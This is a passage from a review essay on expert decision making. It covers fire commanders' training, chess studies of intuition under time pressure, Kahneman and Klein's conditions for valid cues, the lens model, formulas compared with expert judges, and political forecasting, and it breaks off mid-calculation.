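The first experiment began with 48 commanders from 11 fire services. All had about an hour of training with slides and a filmed water rescue, but only half learned the three questions. Within an hour of the training, each commander took charge of three incidents in virtual reality: a house fire with a child reported missing, a road crash, and a fire in a rubbish skip that spread to a shop. Two people dropped out with motion sickness. Each incident included ten scripted events, two of them unusual. In one of these, the temperature rose sharply while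 somebody still needed rescuing, so the commander had to weigh that person's life against the crew's safety. The researchers then repeated all three incidents on a training ground, and later set a real fire in a house for commanders and their crews to fight.

In all three experiments, the commanders with standard training tended to go straight from gathering information to acting. Those who had learned the questions were more likely to form an explicit plan and to anticipate how the incident would develop. Vidulich and Tsang (2026) point out in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, a paper mainly about chess, that these commanders also reacted to unexpected events just as quickly. According to Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services*, the findings transformed the national guidance on incident command for UK fire services. The National Fire Chiefs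 Council's *Decision-making*, which is guidance for control-room staff, also applies the same method to slower decisions, such as arranging relief crews.

The most useful result is that asking questions did not slow decisions, since the obvious objection to asking them at a fire is that there is no time. The result on planning is less surprising, because people who have just practised stating their goals will probably state them more often an hour later. We can't tell from the experiments whether they would still do so after a year of ordinary calls.

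### What the field studies left unmeasured

None of these findings measures how well the decisions turned out, and a commander could do well on all of these measures and still make a bad decision. The naval and anaesthesia figures are shares of decisions that people made in a certain way. The helmet-camera study measured the order in which commanders did things, and the training experiments measured planning, anticipation and speed of response.

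Klein explains that researchers in his tradition rarely score decisions because they study tasks with no known right answer, so they treat experts' strategies as the standard. This works well for deciding what to teach a beginner, but it can't test the experts themselves, who meet the standard by definition. He also argues that recognition is the better strategy in natural settings, because formal comparison breaks down when time is short, goals are vague and the data conflict. That is a good reason not to demand formal comparison from a fire commander, but it doesn't show how often the action that comes to mind is the right one.

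Newer work has not filled the gap. In *Assessing Military Professionals' Endorsement of Decision-Making Assumptions*, Mattingsdal (2026) asked 225 members of the Norwegian armed forces how far they agreed with 11 claims about good decision making. He stresses that this measured their beliefs, not their performance. He also cites recent reviews which found that few naturalistic decision-making researchers use statistics to check whether their studies measure what they are supposed to.

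### First moves in chess

Chess avoids most of these problems. Each serious player has an Elo rating, calculated from results against other rated players. Beginners are rated below 1000, and grandmasters, who hold the highest title, are usually above 2500. Tournament clocks limit thinking time, and chess programs now play well enough to evaluate the best human players.

In 1995 Klein and three colleagues used chess to test the central claim of his model, that the first option an experienced person thinks of is usually a good one. As Klein describes the study, 16 skilled players each looked at four difficult positions and thought aloud while searching for a good move. The researchers recorded the first move each player mentioned, whether or not the player later chose it. Panels of grandmasters had already analysed the games these positions came from and awarded points to every move they thought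 playable.

The grandmasters had given points to only 20 of the 124 legal moves, or 16 per cent. Of the 64 first moves, 41 had earned points, or 64 per cent, compared with about ten if players had named legal moves at random. If every further move a player thought of had the same 64 per cent chance of being playable, the player would need to consider fewer than two moves on average to find a playable one. This is good evidence for the claim.

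But choosing legal moves at random is an easy standard to beat, since most legal moves in a chess position are pointless. Of the 64 first moves, 23 earned no points, so a player who always went with the first idea would have chosen badly in more than a third of these positions. A more demanding test compares a player's first idea with the move the same player chooses after thinking.

In 2012, Moxley and three colleagues compared the first move chess players mentioned with the move they finally chose. They gave players five minutes for each position, recorded what they said, and used a computer to score both moves. Vidulich and Tsang report that the final moves were significantly better, especially in the harder positions. This was true of both the stronger players, whose ratings averaged 2194, and the weaker ones, who averaged 1836.

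The players kept their first idea 45 per cent of the time. In easy positions the stronger group kept it more often than the weaker group (73 per cent against 50), but in hard positions the two groups were almost the same (22 and 25 per cent).

The two studies are compatible, because a player's first idea can be far better than a random move and still be worse than what the player finds a few minutes later. In both studies, however, players may have silently rejected a bad move before saying a better one aloud, which would make the recorded first moves look more intuitive than they were.

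### Masters short of time

Another way to test intuition is to leave no time for anything else. If a master plays well mostly because of recognition, a limit of a few seconds per move should do little harm to their play. A weaker player, who has to work things out, should play much worse than usual.

In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared three chess masters with three much weaker club players. Both groups played games at an ordinary pace, with 90 minutes for 40 moves, and "blitz" games, with only a few minutes per player for the whole game. The club players made worse moves in blitz, but the quality of the masters' moves hardly changed. The researchers concluded that deliberation played only a small part in how masters choose moves.

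Six players is a very small sample, but Vidulich and Tsang describe a more serious problem. A chess expert rated the quality of the moves by eye, and in the slower games these ratings showed no difference between masters and club players. Going by their Elo ratings, the masters should have beaten the club players almost every time. If the rater could not see a difference that large, the rater could easily have missed a drop in the masters' play at speed.

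In 2004 Burns studied blitz tournaments, where each player had five minutes for the whole game. He compared players' blitz rankings with their rankings by ratings earned mostly in slower games. The ratings and the blitz results shared 64 to 81 per cent of their variance, a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. Burns concluded that differences in skill depend largely on fast, intuitive processes. Vidulich and Tsang reply that this leaves 19 to 36 per cent of the variance unexplained.

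Their reply isn't very strong, because luck alone would account for part of the remainder in a short tournament. A better objection is that Burns measured only who beat whom. If every player made twice as many errors in blitz as in slow games, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect, even though everyone played much worse. Burns's figures therefore show that the best slow players are also the best fast ones, but they don't measure how much worse everyone plays at speed.

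Gobet and Simon had tried to measure the loss in 1996, using games in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played several masters or grandmasters at once and so had much less time per move. His performance rating in these games was 2646, compared with 2750 in normal play. Gobet and Simon thought this a small drop and took it as support for the recognition theory. But Vidulich and Tsang cite critics who calculated that it would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about 60th. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 104 points above an opponent should score about 65 per cent against them, enough to win a long match fairly comfortably.

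Two later studies found clearer evidence that time pressure hurts play. In 2003 Chabris and Hearst reported that grandmasters made more and larger blunders when they had about a minute a move than in slower games. In 2016 Chang and Lane found that even in blitz games, players stopped to think over certain moves, and stronger players did this more than weaker ones. The stronger players also blundered less, and the blunders they did make tended to require deeper calculation to avoid. Blitz therefore doesn't test intuition alone, since a strong player can calculate a good deal in ten seconds.

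### Twenty grandmasters at two speeds

Vidulich and Tsang found an unusually good natural experiment at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands, which hosts one of the most prestigious chess tournaments. In 1998 and 1999 the organisers added a blitz event, and 20 grandmasters, rated from 2540 to 2812, played in both. Eight were in the world's top ten at the time, and Kasparov took part in 1999. The standard games allowed an average of three minutes a move, 24 times the blitz average of 7.5 seconds.

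The researchers kept only pairs of opponents who had played each other at both speeds, with at least five moves to score in each game. This left 104 pairs of games, so they could compare each grandmaster's play at the two speeds against the same opponents.

They scored the moves with a chess program called Fritz, which estimates how far ahead one side is in units of a pawn. The error on a move, *d*, is the difference between the program's evaluation of the best move and of the move the player made. It is zero if the program found nothing better. For *n* scored moves, the expected blunder per move is

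(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

This equals the share of moves with an error multiplied by the average size of an error. Despite its name, the measure includes small inaccuracies as well as blunders. Fritz left out standard opening moves, which grandmasters know by heart, and typical forced sequences ending in checkmate.

| | Standard games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
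| Share of moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Expected blunder per move | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Expected blunder per move, winners | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Expected blunder per move, losers | 0.39 | 0.57 |

The expected blunder per move almost doubled in blitz, and it rose for 18 of the 20 players. The 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (0.15 to 0.25 for standard games, 0.31 to 0.45 for blitz), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Over 25 scored moves, the extra error would add up to four and a half pawns per player, and a one-pawn lead is already a considerable advantage. Even the winners of blitz games made larger errors per move than the average player in standard games.

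Comparing winners with losers also helps check the measure. Losers made about twice as much error per move as winners in blitz and about 2.6 times as much in the standard games, so the scores clearly reflect something that matters to the result. The measure is still crude, because losing a pawn by mistake counts as much in a hopeless position as in a level one. Players may also have taken the blitz event less seriously than the famous tournament it accompanied. That could explain part of the difference between blitz and standard play, but it seems unlikely to explain a doubling.

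The same table can also support the other side of the argument. With one twenty-fourth of the time, the grandmasters still chose moves that the program could not improve on in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent in the slow games. Some of those moves were surely easy enough for any club player to find. Still, anyone who attributes grandmasters' strength mainly to slow calculation has to explain why they lost so little accuracy when they had almost no time to calculate.

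### World championship games

Vidulich and Tsang then looked at how players use their time when they can divide it freely. They studied 11 world championship matches with published clock times, played by seven champions from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and another hour for the next 16. A player who reaches move 35 with two minutes left is under severe time pressure until he or she has played move 40.

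The champions made their opening moves quickly, slowed to more than six minutes a move between moves 11 and 20, and then sped up steadily. They averaged less than two minutes a move in the last five moves before the deadline at move 40. Their errors increased from move 21 to move 40 as they sped up. After move 40, with new time on the clock, they slowed down again and their errors fell sharply.

Moves 41 to 45 are not a fair comparison for judging this apparent effect of time pressure. A player who blunders at move 38 may resign, which removes that game from the sample of later moves. Players in this era also often adjourned unfinished games after the first session and analysed them overnight with assistants, so some of the accurate moves after the deadline may reflect hours of study that the clock did not record.

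Comparing fast and slow moves within the same games is more informative. Vidulich and Tsang called a move fast if the recorded clock time had not advanced by a minute. Fast moves generally had a lower expected blunder than slow ones, probably because champions moved quickly when the position was easy and stopped to think when it was hard, rather than because they play better without thinking.

The exception was moves 36 to 40, just before the deadline, when the expected blunder for fast moves rose sharply and passed that of slow moves. Vidulich and Tsang also compared all fast moves from move 21 on by how much time the player had left. Those made with five minutes or less before the deadline had a much higher expected blunder than those made with more time. Champions who chose to move fast were usually right to do so, but time pressure forced them to move fast in difficult positions too.

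Players made the fewest errors on fast moves, but those errors tended to be large, worth more than a pawn. The longer they spent on a move, the more often they erred and the smaller their errors were. Players who thought for a long time about a hard position seem to have usually avoided large errors, though they didn't always find the best move.

Vidulich and Tsang acknowledge that any of the fast moves could reflect earlier thinking, because a player can think during the opponent's turn. If she spends five minutes working out her reply to the move she expects, and the opponent then plays it, she can answer in a second. The clock would record a fast move, although she took five minutes to choose it. They suggest testing this with a computer opponent that replies instantly, so that the human can't think during its turn.

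### How much of the skill is fast

Vidulich and Tsang conclude that their results are inconsistent with the view that expertise rests primarily on fast, intuitive processes. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, and how large the effect of time looks depends on what it is compared with.

Hurrying makes experts worse, but by much less than the gap between them and everyone else. Kasparov's rating of 2646 in simultaneous games was still well above the usual grandmaster level and more than 1,600 points above a beginner's. Burns's correlations also indicate that players kept most of the skill they had gained from years of practice when they had to play fast.

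Experts who decide fast do much worse than other experts, or than they themselves do with more time. With less time, the grandmasters at Wijk aan Zee nearly doubled their error per move, an increase about three-quarters as large as the gap between winners and losers in the standard games. Someone choosing between two surgeons would care about training if one of them were untrained, but if both were excellent, whether they had time to think would matter more.

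None of these studies can cleanly separate intuitive skill from deliberate skill. Players still do some calculation even at 7.5 seconds a move, and strong players calculate faster than weak ones, so the skill that remains in blitz isn't all recognition. Recognition also helps in slow games by suggesting which moves are worth calculating. The Wijk aan Zee study included no weaker players, so it can't show whether experts' play suffers less than novices' when time runs short. That was Calderwood's original question, but her sample of six players provides only weak evidence on it.

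The results count less against Klein's model than against the popular version of it. The model includes mental simulation, which takes time and is much like a chess player looking several moves ahead, so it would also predict more errors when time pressure prevents this. Vidulich and Tsang acknowledge that the model includes this deliberate step, but they object that Klein emphasizes intuition. They quote him as writing in 2015 that experienced people "rarely engage in the process of choosing among several options". That description is hard to reconcile with Moxley's players, who abandoned their first idea in more than three-quarters of the hard positions.

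### From the chessboard to the fire

Chess is about as regular as an environment can be. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every game ends in a result that nobody disputes. If recognition alone were enough anywhere, it should be enough for chess players who have played since childhood. They still make so many errors when they rely on it that there is reason to think a fire commander's first idea might also be improved.

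However, regularity helps deliberation as well as recognition. A grandmaster who calculates four moves ahead knows exactly where each piece will stand, but a commander who imagines a crew climbing a staircase can't learn by imagining longer whether the fire has already weakened it. Extra time to think might therefore help less at a fire than in chess, or it might help more if the commander used it to send somebody to look.

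Field command and timed chess also call for different kinds of decision. Klein lists little time, experienced people, a changing situation and unclear goals as conditions that favour recognition. Comparing options makes more sense when people have to find the best option, do complex calculations, justify their choice or settle a conflict between priorities. He cites the choice of a new bullet for the Denver police, who had plenty of time and had to satisfy both officers and citizens. Chess has features from both lists, but it depends unusually heavily on calculation and on finding the best move, because a strong opponent will punish one that is merely acceptable. A fire commander has no opponent looking for mistakes, and several different ways of attacking the fire may work. A military commander does face such an opponent, so in this respect chess is closer to war than to firefighting.

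Vidulich and Tsang acknowledge that applying their findings to other fields will take more work. They see a parallel in surgery, where Moulton and colleagues observed in 2010 that experienced surgeons slow down when they reach a difficult step or something unexpected happens. The surgeons turned off the music, asked colleagues to stop talking, and sometimes briefly stopped operating. Chess champions similarly save their time for hard positions. This suggests that part of expertise in both fields is knowing when a decision needs more time.

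A fire keeps growing while the commander thinks, whereas a surgeon can often pause. To decide whether another 30 seconds of thought is worthwhile, the commander would need to know how much it is likely to improve the decision and how much worse the fire will get in the meantime. Chess can give a rough idea of the improvement under ideal conditions, but not of the harm from waiting, because the position stays the same while the player thinks.

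## Whether the environment gives the expert valid cues

Chess players can learn from experience because the rules never change, so a pattern that was dangerous last year is still dangerous today. Fires are less regular, but a building that is about to collapse probably gives some early signs. Kahneman and Klein describe a task environment as high-validity if it has "stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and subsequent events", or between cues and the results of possible actions. In a zero-validity environment, outcomes are effectively unpredictable. A cue is identifiable if somebody could in principle specify it, even if the expert who relies on it can't.

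Kahneman and Klein rate validity as fairly high in medicine and firefighting, but about zero for long-term political forecasts and predictions of a single stock's price. They reason that if public information could show that a share was going to rise, investors would already have bought it and raised its price. In a fire, the warning signs in a roof stay just as reliable when more firefighters learn them.

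### Uncertain but valid

A valid environment can still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give the examples of poker and warfare, where the best moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it.

A poker player holds four hearts, needs a fifth to win, and has one card to come. She has seen six cards, so 46 are left, of which nine are hearts. Her chance of winning is 9/46, or about 20 per cent. If the pot is more than about four times the bet she has to match, she should match it, even though she will lose about four times out of five. The relation between what she can see and how often she wins is the same every night, so she can learn it.

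The price of a share next year may be no more uncertain than a card player's next card, but the player has cues to which bets are favourable, while the stockbroker, if Kahneman and Klein are right, has none. One bad result is weak evidence about an expert's skill in an uncertain but valid environment, because a fire commander may read a fire correctly, choose the best action and still lose the building.

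### Why practice needs stable cues

Herbert Simon defined intuition as recognition, which means it can draw only on past cases. If a cue and an outcome were linked only by chance in those cases, the link won't hold in the next case, and a person who has learned it perfectly will do no better than one who has learned nothing. More practice doesn't help, because it only adds more chance links to memory. Larrick and Feiler similarly hold that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

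People who practice without valid cues still become faster and more fluent, and some build up impressive records by chance. If 1,000 people guess at random each year whether a share will rise or fall, about 31 will be right five years in a row. Kahneman and Klein call the financial industry a rich source of such lucky individuals, who naturally come to believe they are skilled.

Validity alone doesn't produce skill. The person also needs long practice and quick, clear feedback, and some people learn faster than others. Practice and feedback depend on the learner's opportunities, whereas validity is a property of the environment. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, a chapter that sets out similar conditions, also treats regularity as a property of the environment, and describes regular outcomes as learnable by humans or algorithms.

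### The cues that nurses could not name

Kahneman and Klein's best example of valid but hidden cues comes from neonatal intensive care. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When the researchers asked how they knew, the nurses at first couldn't say.

The researchers then asked about particular infants, using the same kind of interview that Klein's team had used with fire commanders. From these accounts they compiled a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse reasoning from general medical knowledge would have misread them. Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme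 for new staff.

Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, used this interview method with 14 highly experienced and five less experienced nurses from three hospitals. The experienced group averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care. Their managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients, so their expertise was again judged by reputation.

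The nurses are good evidence that an expert can use real cues without being able to list them, but weaker evidence of how valid those cues are. In interviews about memorable incidents, nurses tend to recall the infants they were right to worry about. Measuring validity would also require counting the infants who showed the same signs and stayed well, and Kahneman and Klein report no such count. Now that the cues are written down, other people can check them against later cases.

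### The lens model

Psychologists can measure validity separately from the judge's skill. The method comes from Egon Brunswik, who in the 1950s described people as seeing the world through a lens made of cues. For example, a doctor can't observe an infection directly, but she can infer it from the patient's temperature, colour and breathing.

To apply the model, a researcher needs a judge who has predicted an outcome in many cases, along with the cues and the true outcome for each case. The researcher fits two linear formulas, each of which multiplies every cue by a weight and adds up the results. One formula predicts the outcomes from the cues, and the other predicts the judge's answers from the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two, which Tucker published in 1964:

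*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

All the symbols are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

- *r*ₐ (achievement) is the correlation between the judge's answers and the true outcomes, and so measures the judge's accuracy.
- *R*ₑ (environmental predictability) is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula that best predicts them from the cues.
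- *R*ₛ (consistency) is the correlation between the judge's answers and the formula that best predicts those answers. It is 1 if the judge always weighs the cues in the same way.
- *G* (matching) is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the judge gives most weight to the cues that matter most.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge has picked up something real that the formulas miss.

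Suppose that *C* is zero and the judge is very good, with *G* = 0.95 and *R*ₛ = 0.85. In a predictable environment, where *R*ₑ = 0.9, her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.73, and her answers account for about half of the variation in outcomes. In an environment where *R*ₑ = 0.3, her accuracy is about 0.24 and her answers account for about 6 per cent of the variation, although she knows the cues equally well and applies them just as steadily. Even a perfect judge using these cues could not get above 0.3 in the second environment.

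*R*ₑ depends on which cues the researcher has measured. If a researcher had modelled infections in newborns using only the textbook signs, *R*ₑ might have been low, and the nurses' unlisted cues would have appeared in *C*. If *C* is 0.4 in the unpredictable environment above, the second half of the equation adds about 0.20, raising the judge's accuracy from 0.24 to 0.44. Meehl's professor with the broken leg is another example, since the formula's cues did not include the leg. A high *R*ₑ therefore shows that an environment offers valid cues, but a low one may only mean that the researcher measured the wrong cues or combined them badly.

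### What five decades of studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth collected studies from 1954 to 2006 that measured these quantities. Their working paper covers 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgements. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and reaches the same main conclusions. The detailed figures here come from the working paper.

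| Quantity | Average over 259 tasks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (*r*ₐ) | 0.55 |
| Matching (*G*) | 0.81 |
| Environmental predictability (*R*ₑ) | 0.79 |
| Consistency (*R*ₛ) | 0.80 |
| Unmodelled knowledge (*C*) | 0.05 |

People were fairly accurate overall. Accuracy was higher in more predictable environments, as the equation requires, but the correlation was only 0.40. Accuracy correlated more strongly with matching (0.77) and consistency (0.52). Matching and consistency were almost unrelated to predictability, so people used the cues about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones.

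The collection is a poor test of Kahneman and Klein's view, although it seems to show that validity matters less than the judge. The typical task was quite predictable, and a sample with few very unpredictable tasks can't show how much low predictability harms judgment. About four-fifths of the tasks were also laboratory exercises, many with only two or three cues that the experimenter had chosen and supplied. In the 48 field studies, predictability did correlate with consistency (0.52). People working in noisy environments thus seem to lose accuracy both because the cues are weak and because they use the cues less consistently.

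Experts did no better than novices. Their average *G*, which measures how well they weighed the cues, was lower (0.68 against 0.83), but their tasks were less predictable and involved more unmodelled knowledge. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for these differences, experts weighed the cues as well as novices did and were more consistent. The average *C*, which measures unmodelled knowledge, was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. This suggests that the experts were using information the researchers had left out, or combining the cues in ways a linear formula can't capture.

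These averages may be too low. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* covers 31 such studies with 1,151 participants and corrects for faults in their design, such as errors in measuring the outcome. Without these corrections, researchers underestimate how accurate people are.

### Professions with and without skill

Comparing professions is a simpler way to see the effect of the environment. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) reviewed studies of many kinds of expert and sorted the professions by how well their members performed. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists.

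| Evidence of skill | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Stockbrokers |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |
| Test pilots, chess masters | Court judges |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | College admissions officers, personnel selectors |
| Photo interpreters | Intelligence analysts |

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others.

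Almost everyone in the right-hand column has to predict what people will do, while most of those in the left-hand column judge things. Grain stays the same while an inspector examines it, but a job applicant may behave differently in the interview and on the job. The skilled professions also have more predictable problems, recurring tasks, and feedback on the results. Their experts can break a problem into parts, analyse it with objective methods and use decision aids. They are more likely to agree about what they are looking at, and people expect them to make some errors.

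Shanteau used this contrast to explain why the research literature was so divided. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static subjects, such as physics. Each group generalised from the experts it had picked. Kahneman and Klein later reached a similar conclusion about their own two camps.

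The lists can't show which of these features matters most, because the features usually occur together. Physics, for example, has nearly all of them, while clinical psychology has nearly none. Test pilots are skilled even though their situation changes by the second, as a fire commander's does, so skill doesn't require a static subject. Some features may be results of expertise as well as causes of it. Objective methods and decision aids exist partly because earlier experts in the field developed them, so a young field may lack them even though its subject is regular enough to learn.

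"Poor performance" probably also means somewhat different things in different professions. A stockbroker's picks can be compared with the market, but people often disagree about what sentence a court should have passed.

### Formulas against experts

If people find it hard to use weak cues, a formula that uses the same cues may do better, as Meehl found in most of the comparisons he collected. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that such a formula can be built without the right answers. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles, taken from a set of 861, whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Other people had already diagnosed the patients independently. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgements from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

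Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that human judgement is noisy. A clinician who sees the same profile twice may give two different answers because she is tired or has just seen a very disturbed patient. Her formula keeps her general policy and removes the variation. In the lens model, this means setting *R*ₛ to 1. If *C* is zero, the accuracy of the judge in the earlier example would rise from 0.73 to 0.86 in the predictable environment and from 0.24 to 0.29 in the unpredictable one. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that the same change would raise average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64.

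Replacing the judge also loses whatever she knew that the formula doesn't capture. With *C* at 0.4 in the unpredictable environment, she scores 0.44 and the formula still scores 0.29. Karelaia and Hogarth found that formulas had a smaller advantage over judges with more expertise. On average, however, the gain from consistency was larger than the loss of private knowledge. In a newer meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) also found that formulas of this kind beat the judges, with a larger advantage where the outcome was objective.

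William Grove and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2000. They gathered 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, that compared an expert's judgment with a mechanical rule on the same task. The rule was more accurate in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the expert was more accurate in only eight. The rules were much more accurate at predicting college grades, job turnover and suicide attempts, and at diagnosing throat infections.

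By these figures, formulas did at least as well as experts in 94 per cent of the studies, and experts did at least as well as formulas in 54 per cent. Which figure matters depends on the costs. When the two perform equally well, the formula is the better choice if it is cheap and the expert's time is expensive, but the expert is the better choice if she has to examine the patient anyway.

Kahneman and Klein deny that such results prove experts incompetent. The tasks were mostly noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the experts. They point out that none of these studies caught clinicians overlooking a highly valid cue that the formula used. In their view, people with enough experience and quick feedback will find simple, strong cues. Formulas have the advantage with weak cues, because statistics can detect a slight tendency over hundreds of cases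 and the formula then applies it every time. In loan decisions, for example, few borrowers default, so each cue is a weak predictor, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers.

Kahneman and Klein's paper contains a case that fits this view less well. They cite Michael Lewis's account of baseball scouts, who paid too little attention to important variables and too much to how a player looked. They describe the scouts as having had ample opportunity to learn. If so, people can spend whole careers in a reasonably valid environment without finding the usable cues, perhaps because it is so easy to judge a player by his looks.

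Formulas also do better at the opposite extreme, when an environment is so predictable that people err only through lapses of attention. Kahneman and Klein give the example of the automatic train at an airport. Experts have the best case for relying on their own judgement between these extremes, where strong cues exist but nobody has yet listed or measured them, as with the nurses.

### Whether the argument is circular

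The account can be criticized as circular. If we trust experts only in valid environments, but know that an environment is valid only because experts succeed in it, the theory reduces to the claim that experts succeed where they succeed. Kahneman and Klein come close to this reasoning when they discuss the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored political forecasts for some 15 years. They write that the outcome was not obvious when he began, then infer from the experts' consistent failure to beat untrained newspaper readers that the problem lies in the environment and that the task is impossible.

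Validity is defined as a relation between cues and outcomes, without reference to experts, so the definition is not circular. In the lens model, a researcher can calculate *R*ₑ from records of cues and outcomes, without asking anyone for a judgement. A formula that predicts better than chance shows that the environment has some validity, whether or not any human has learned to use it. In the studies where formulas beat clinicians, there must have been some valid cues. The argument about stock prices also rests on how markets work rather than on how stockbrokers perform.

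These tests are much better at showing that valid cues exist than at ruling them out. A formula may fail because there is nothing to learn or because the researcher left out the right cue. Before the interviews with nurses, for example, a search of the medical literature would have missed some of the signs they were using. The tests also need a measurable outcome and many similar past cases. Without these, nobody can calculate validity, and people tend to rely on what seems plausible. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) suggests that important tasks in intelligence analysis arguably meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, although Shanteau had listed intelligence analysts among the poor performers. The two assessments may concern different tasks, but without measurements it is hard to say which is right.

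Evidence could therefore refute Kahneman and Klein's claim. If a group of forecasters kept beating chance in an environment that Kahneman and Klein had called unpredictable, that would show the two had misjudged it.

### Political forecasts, long and short

Tetlock's first study is the main evidence for calling long-term political forecasting a zero-validity task. According to Collins's summary in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, but they barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a probability of 33 per cent. Years of experience made no difference, as one would expect if there was nothing to learn from practice.

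However, the experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, though not newspaper readers. This suggests that some knowledge of politics helps and that a person can get most of the benefit from a newspaper, so the environment's validity is low but not zero.

The choice of questions also affected the result. According to a post on Econlib (2005), an economics website, Tetlock deliberately asked fairly hard and controversial questions. He left out those whose answers experts would have thought obvious, using what he called the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. The post accepts that experts are overconfident about controversial questions but denies that this applies to the core findings of their fields. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the study to dismiss expertise in general. It is a weaker defense of the experts, because people usually consult them about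 questions whose answers aren't obvious.

Kahneman and Klein support the label with a thought experiment. Hitler, Stalin and Mao could each have been conceived female, and the 20th century would then have gone very differently, in ways nobody could have predicted. This is a strong reason to doubt detailed forecasts decades ahead, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts for the next six months, when the leaders are already in office and their armies are in place.

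Tetlock's later work supports this. In forecasting tournaments that began in 2011, he and his colleagues scored thousands of volunteers on political and economic questions, most of which had an answer within about a year. The best, whom he called superforecasters, stayed ahead in later years, which luck can't easily explain. Goldfarb and colleagues, citing a 2015 book by Tetlock and Gardner, write that superforecasters did significantly better than both unstructured experts and purely statistical methods.

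This doesn't contradict the 2009 paper, which applied the label "zero validity" only to long-term forecasts. But readers can easily apply it to politics as a whole, and the tournaments show that this would be wrong. The tournaments don't show that fast intuition works in politics, because superforecasters typically look up how often similar events have happened, break the question into parts and revise their estimates as news comes in. An environment can offer cues that reward this slow work but are too weak for anyone to learn from experience alone.

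The validity of cues depends on the question and on how far ahead the expert must predict. An analyst may have good cues to whether a government will survive the month but almost none to whether the country will be a democracy in 30 years, even though she may feel she knows the country equally well in both cases.

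## How feedback teaches good and bad intuitions

An experienced nurse can recognize signs of infection in a newborn that a nurse in her first week misses because she hasn't yet seen enough sick infants. Kahneman and Klein's second condition for skilled intuition is therefore an adequate chance to learn, by which they mean long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

The amount of practice needed varies with the skill. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, while the usual estimate for a chess master is 10,000 hours. Larrick and Feiler point out that researchers arrived at such figures by finding people who were already experts and counting their hours. Most people with little talent had probably given up by then, so 10,000 hours is the typical requirement for a gifted person. Some players have become grandmasters in 3,000 hours.

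### Clear and unclear feedback

A weather forecaster who estimates the chance of rain over the next 24 hours learns a day later whether it rained. "Rain" means the same thing every time, and she repeats the exercise daily for years. Larrick and Feiler give this as a model of good feedback. An emergency physician also makes many quick judgments, but sees only the immediate result. Even if he hears later how a patient did, the outcome depends partly on other doctors' treatment and on what the patient did at home. The patients who come back to him aren't typical, so they may mislead him about how well his first treatment worked.

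Feedback can also be good for one part of a job and poor for another. Kahneman and Klein say that psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but that feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A therapist can see at once that a remark has upset a patient. If the patient is depressed again five years later, the therapist may never hear of it, and if she does, she can't easily tell whether her treatment failed or something else went wrong in the patient's life.

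Ambiguous feedback may also explain why the statisticians in Kahneman and Tversky's first study had poor intuitions about how many cases an experiment needs, despite years of running experiments. When an experiment finds no effect, researchers can't tell from the result alone whether there is no effect or the sample was too small to detect it. They can therefore run undersized experiments for decades without getting clear evidence that their samples are too small.

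Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, explains why poor feedback does so much damage to intuition. Much of people's intuition comes from effortlessly keeping track of how often things happen, but they can only keep track of what they encounter. "You cannot learn from feedback you do not receive," he writes, and some of the feedback people do receive only makes them more confident of a mistaken belief.

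### How many cases it takes

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much experience a person needs. Suppose that a nurse suspects that a certain skin colour is a sign of infection, and that half of the infants she checks turn out to be infected. If the cue is useless, it will be right half the time. Suppose its true accuracy is *p*. She wants to run only a 5 per cent risk of being fooled by a useless cue (in a two-sided test) and to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of cases she needs is roughly

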